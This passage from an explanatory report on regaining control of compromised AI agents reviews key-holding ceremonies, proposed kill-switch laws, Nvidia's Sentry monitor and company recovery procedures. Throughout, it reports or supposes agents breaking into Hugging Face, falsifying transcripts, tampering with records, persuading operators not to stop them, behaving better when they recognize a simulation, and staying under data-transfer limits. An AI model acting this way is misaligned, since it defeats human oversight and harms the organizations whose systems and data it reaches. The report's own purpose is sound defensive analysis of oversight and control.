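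One of them had lost his part. On November 21, a week after the planned close of voting, the association announced that nobody could ever recover the result. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in the announcement, which the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure* reproduces. No attacker was involved, and the encryption worked as designed.

The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could work out the result or read individual votes without the third. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently thought such collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association started a new election at once. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the trustee resigned and that the association decided to require only two of the three parts in future.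 If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their part, requiring all three fails about 6% of the time, and requiring two fails about 0.1% of the time.

Under the new rule, two dishonest trustees can now break the secrecy of the ballot. Collusion matters less for a recovery trigger, because a company can usually repair a false recovery, so there is even less reason to require every holder to contribute. There is less reason still for a key that unlocks the backups, because a company that has lost access to its only clean backup has nothing to restore, while the association could ask its members to vote again.

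According to heise online, the election page showed which trustees had supplied their parts, so anyone could see what was missing once the count was due, but by then it was too late to issue new keys. If the trustees had decrypted a dummy ballot before voting opened, they could have discovered the loss in time. People who hold credentials for a recovery mechanism can also catch a loss early by using them on a harmless test every few weeks. Recovery by default has an advantage here, because someone who has to renew an agent's permission every day will find out within a day that her card is gone.

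### Key ceremonies that keep working

IANA manages a divided key that people have used successfully for years. It is the root key of the internet's name system, which translates the names in web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the system's answers, and they all ultimately depend on this key. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that people usually gather four times a year to use the root key to sign the working keys for the following quarter.

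The DNSSEC root key sits in a secure hardware device. Seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, control access to the smart cards that activate it, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. Any three are enough, so five would have to be missing to prevent a ceremony. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* describes how the procedure further divides control during the ceremony. The cards are kept in deposit boxes that each need two keys, one held by an officer and one by the ceremony administrator. Two other people open the safes, and stand-ins are available if someone cannot perform a role.

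IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists a separate group who hold shares of a recovery key. IANA also replaces officers routinely, including one at the October 2024 ceremony and two at the next, in February 2025. The cryptologists had to cancel an election because one person lost a key, but if one officer lost a key here, the other six could still supply the three needed.

In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers describes supplying a key, watching the whole process, and checking the serial numbers and seals on tamper-evident bags. Unlike Bybit's signers, who had a page to look at, these witnesses can inspect physical objects that no software can alter. An outside auditor also attends, and IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs so that people who were not in the room can look for mistakes. A ceremony does not guarantee these checks, and BTW Media warns that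 solemn language and restricted rooms can create confidence even if power remains concentrated or nobody can verify the output.

The schedule leaves weeks to recover from a problem. The keys signed at each of the four ceremonies from October 2024 to July 2025 were for a quarter that began 48 to 77 days later. If too few officers turned up or a safe would not open, IANA could try again the following week. Deepwater Horizon's crew had less than ten minutes, and the engineer in the Friday-night example may not have much longer.

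The ceremonies also resemble the renewals required under recovery by default, because the working keys expire unless people regularly sign new ones. They suggest that people can keep renewing an approval carefully for years if they do it only a few times a year, in person and from a script. But a quarterly check is far too slow to catch a compromised agent, so the procedure fits decisions that are rare and can wait, such as replacing the clean copy from which a company restores its systems, issuing new keys to operators or restarting an agent after a serious compromise.

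The record does not show how well the officers would resist someone trying to mislead them. They follow a published script whose purpose everyone understands, and they seldom face the hardest part of an operator's job, which is judging an ambiguous situation under pressure.

### Wells and thieves compared with AI agents

None of the operators in these cases could talk to the adversary. The Deepwater Horizon crew faced a well, and the page at Bybit could not have answered a signer who asked why a transfer looked odd. A question that the makers of a static deception did not foresee can expose it. An AI agent can answer such questions with a new explanation each time, so operators who investigate by asking it may end up more reassured than before. The nearest thing to persuasion in these cases came from colleagues. On Deepwater Horizon's bridge, the BP representative said that the crew had closed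 the well. This was a sincere mistake, but the same reassurance would help an agent trying to keep an operator from acting.

The difference in speed is less clear. The Bybit thieves had to break into a supplier and time their work to a developer's working day, while an agent can start with permissions it already has and work at any hour. But the crew in the blowout had much less time than OpenAI's staff had between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

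Operators also have some advantages over an AI agent that the victims of human attackers lacked. A company can stop an agent on any machine the company controls by cutting the power, while Bybit could not switch off the thieves. The company can also repeatedly put copies of its agent through simulated emergencies to see whether they falsify a display or try to talk an operator out of stopping them. An agent that recognizes the simulation may behave better than it would in a real emergency, but Bybit had no way to rehearse with the actual thieves.

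## What laws, standards and written procedures require of operators

The master of Deepwater Horizon had overriding authority in matters of safety but did not know that it covered disconnecting the rig from the well. Written rules can specify in advance who may stop a system, how much evidence they need and how quickly they must decide. Governments have begun to write such rules for AI, so far focusing mainly on who has the authority.

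| Rule | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Article 14 leaves this to them | Law, but its high-risk duties do not apply yet |
| UK cybersecurity advice | The organization running the agent | A detected or reported incident | Interim advice, August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed type of incident has occurred | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
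| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | A system has become uncontrollable | Senate fast-track failed, September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | US Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer does not act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Recommendations, November 2026 |

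### One person to stop, two to act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An agent that only manages a company's servers may not count as high-risk.

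The Act sets stricter rules for some actions than for stopping a system. When a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a similar rule for computer systems called dual authorization, under which a privileged command runs only if two authorized people approve it. NIST recommends rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organizations to weigh the risks of dual authorization where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. In the earlier illustration, requiring two operators to agree cut the chance of recovery from 70% to 49%. The catalogue also includes dual authorization for deleting backups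 and audit records, where the rule fits better because deletion can nearly always wait.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The advice tells organizations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions to acting alone, and to strengthen the controls as autonomy increases (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the security firm Checkmarx says he wants someone to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

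The advice also says that organizations should make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them. This would have helped Hugging Face, whose attackers remained unidentified for nine days after the break-in began. A label naming the agent's owner could have led to a phone call much sooner, though an agent that is hiding might remove the label.

The advice has no legal force, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. The UK's AI minister has said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will probably include AI provisions, but TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports they would focus on reporting and disclosing incidents.

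### The American bills

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts.

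If a "covered incident" occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down and concealment of the system's actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, even if there are no casualties.

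The definition fits influence on operators less well, because an agent that persuades an operator not to give a shutdown order has not interfered with any order. Officials would have to argue instead that the agent was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which the bill also covers.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so officials could treat the break-in as excluded, or they could treat it as covered because the harm happened on another company's machines. The falsified transcripts would be harder to count as a covered incident because they were inside the test.

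The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". Officials would then check compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. The company could petition against the order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Violations of the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. A company would therefore gain little by stalling. The bill does not set conditions for a safe restart.

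Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the developer. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to pass it by unanimous consent and that Senator Rand Paul objected, fearing that an open-ended mandate would cover search engines and medical software. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

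The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules.

### California's order and what followed

California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026 told state agencies to report by November 16 on whether an AI kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not create a kill switch, though it is often described as doing so. Newsom also wanted the agencies to consider having an independent organization continually verify that the switch worked, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*.

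The resulting report recommends giving the state a shutdown power. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendation as authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a duty on companies to develop verified containment procedures. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in if the developer could not or would not. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

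Under the procedures described by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would work with cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would test periodically whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the report, however, disabling a model already running on someone else's servers would be difficult.

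"Compelling evidence" is a reasonable standard for a government deciding whether to switch off a product used by millions. It is too high for the engineer on the Friday night shift, who can pause one agent and restart it the next morning. If she waits for compelling evidence, the customer records will be gone. Officials also depend on developers to report incidents. Current Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly. The recommendations would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reports would help other possible victims, but they could still come too late to stop an incident like the one on July 19, when OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in less than six hours.

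None of this was law in early December. In late November, Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the bills before lawmakers passed them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), his successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely to decide whether to call a special session. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

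### A trigger without an operator

All these rules leave the decision with a person, but Sentry, a security system for AI agents that Nvidia described in October 2026, can act without one. It runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor with its own software (NVIDIA, 2026). The processor sits on the only route between the agent's machine and the AI model that drives the agent. An agent that took over its own machine would still not control the BlueField-4.

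Sentry examines an agent in two ways. A gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against written access rules. A second component reads the machine's memory from outside to see what is running, so it does not rely on the agent's own reports. If the agent breaks the rules, the processor can cut it off. Nvidia claims that this takes milliseconds and that the processor keeps records in which any tampering would show. An independent test of the speed would be useful.

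One of Sentry's checks compares the agent's software with a fingerprint of the approved version, and it should be relatively reliable because that version seldom changes. Sentry can also use AI models to judge whether an agent's messages have drifted from its usual behavior, but this check is more likely to raise false alarms, as the file-integrity checker did.

Sentry's greatest advantage is against preemptive action. In the earlier illustration, an automatic barrier that stopped half of all harmful attempts would cut the success rate of an agent that acts at once from 20% to 10%. Faster operators could not do this. But the barrier stops only what the policy forbids or the detector recognizes. An agent that is allowed to send files to a supplier could hide stolen records among them.

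People also have to write the policy, and an agent that helps them could argue for an exception months before using it. After a quarantine, someone has to decide whether to restore the agent, from which backup, and when to let it run again. Sentry takes the most hurried decision away from the operator, but she still makes the slower ones, which give the agent more time to influence her.

### When stopping does its own damage

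Frequent or automatic stops can disrupt services that depend on an agent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June had already shown that a blunt stop can have worldwide effects.

The NCSC has a related concern about using AI to defend networks, because defenders, unlike attackers, mind breaking things. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organizations can automate the least risky ones first. The least risky actions often only advise a person.

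A company can apply the same logic to an agent by automating the mildest useful response. It might let a detector block new outgoing connections or pause the agent for a few minutes, but leave a full restore to people. Three needless five-minute pauses a week add up to 13 hours a year, which many businesses could tolerate. The AI Kill Switch Act lists similar steps, from slowing a system down to moving its work to a backup or an earlier version, and would require officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure.

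This reply depends on how good the fallback is. Losing an agent for five minutes is harmless if it sorts invoices, but may not be if it controls hospital equipment. An attacker could also keep an agent offline by feeding it instructions that make it break the policy repeatedly. If a company cannot run an essential service without its agent, no choice of trigger will solve that problem, and any outage would expose it.

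### Six procedures against three routes

Companies can change their own procedures without waiting for a law. The table rates six measures against the three routes through the operator. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the measures against an agent that was resisting recovery.

| Measure | Influence | Concealment | Preemptive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the agent cannot write to | Some help | Strong help | Little help |
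| Triggers written in advance | Strong help | Depends on the records | Some help, by saving time |
| Key holders separated from the agent | Strong help | Little help | Little help |
| Cheap and reversible recovery | Some help | Some help | Some help, by saving time |
| Unannounced drills | Reveal weaknesses | Reveal weaknesses | Reveal slow responses |
| Independent approval of restart | Strong help at restart | Some help at restart | Little help |

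The last column is weak because an agent that acts in the first minute has often finished before any procedure begins. Narrow permissions and automatic barriers therefore have to provide most of the protection.

An organization can send an agent's activity logs to a separate system as the agent works, so that the agent cannot change or delete them. There is fairly good evidence that this kind of protection works. Protected storage kept Chen and colleagues' backups safe, and OpenAI says the tampering it observed in the Hugging Face incident did not reach the logs its monitors use.

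An accurate log can still contain misleading text. If an agent labels a transfer "routine backup", the log will preserve that label. It helps to store network measurements, such as the destination and the number of bytes, separately from the agent's descriptions. Logs take up storage, create a privacy risk when they contain copies of customers' data, and above all take people time to read. OpenAI's staff had intact evidence in May and June but did not stop the run.

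**Written triggers.** If a trigger is fixed in advance, such as a limit on outgoing data, the engineer does not have to weigh the agent's explanation. In the earlier chain of five human stages, each with a 90% success rate, recovery succeeds about 59% of the time. If a written trigger raised the rates for interpreting, deciding and authorizing to 98% each, recovery would succeed about 76% of the time.

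People may still disregard the trigger, as a third of the students in the robot experiment by Őrsi and colleagues disregarded their instructions. There is no public record yet of how well OpenAI's new on-call rule works.

If recovery starts when an agent sends out 10 gigabytes in a day, an agent that knows this limit could send 9 gigabytes every day, or 270 in a month. A second limit on the monthly total would catch this, and keeping both numbers out of the agent's files would make the limits harder to avoid. The main drawback is false recoveries, along with the work of updating the limits as the agent's job changes.

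The key holders who can authorize recovery need not be the people who work with the agent every day. A company could prevent the agent from sending them messages and keep their credentials off any machine it can use. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best reason to do this, but no experiment has tested whether isolation improves recovery decisions.

Isolating the holder from the agent has a drawback, because the agent's daily users know best what is normal. A holder who never sees the agent at work may approve a false recovery, or may rely on a colleague whom the agent has already convinced. She can rely less on colleagues by reading the protected records herself. Separation also fails if nobody can reach her, for example on a Friday night, so she needs deputies, and the engineer on duty still needs the power to order a short pause alone.

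**Cheap recovery.** The agent's best argument for delay is often true: stopping it now will interrupt something important. Frequent backups, a tested fallback and a quick way to undo a mistaken stop make that argument weaker. In the earlier model of persuasion, where a false recovery costs *F* and a missed compromise costs *L*, the limit on missed compromises works out at

0.3 × *F*/*L*,

as a share of all cases. Halving the cost of a false recovery therefore halves the number of compromises that the agent can talk a rational operator into missing.

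The restores by Chen and colleagues suggest that cheap recovery is practical for a single agent's files. Larger systems will be harder to restore, and a backup cannot undo a data leak. Spare capacity and a second supplier also cost money every month, even when nothing goes wrong.

**Unannounced drills.** In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A vendor's survey is weak evidence about companies in general, but accidents in other fields show that untested safeguards can have unnoticed faults. Deepwater Horizon's emergency equipment had hidden wiring and battery faults, and the cryptologists' association could have discovered that its key was missing by running a dummy ballot.

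A useful drill tests the people as well as the switch. The organizers simulate a compromised agent without telling anyone on the shift, and time each stage from the first alert to a confirmed stop. A few failures can reveal a problem, but a company would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 10%. At one drill a month, that would take nearly two and a half years.

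Drills take staff time and can cause outages. An agent could also exploit them by telling the engineer that a real alarm is only a drill. Staff should therefore treat every alarm as real until the agent has stopped, and the organizers should confirm that an alarm was a drill only after that.

**Independent approval of restart.** After a stop, the engineers want their service back and may be short of sleep, so they are badly placed to judge whether the agent is safe. OpenAI judged its own work before both of its restarts, and the July restart went wrong within hours. Outside approval might not have helped, but METR and Redwood Research did find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during their pilot review.

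An outside reviewer may not be fully independent. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's experts therefore suggest that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them. A small business could get some of the benefit by asking a manager from another department, who isn't responsible for keeping the agent online, to do the review. That manager would need access to the protected records and should not rely on a summary from another copy of the same model. The review would make the outage longer, which the company can bear more easily if its fallback works.
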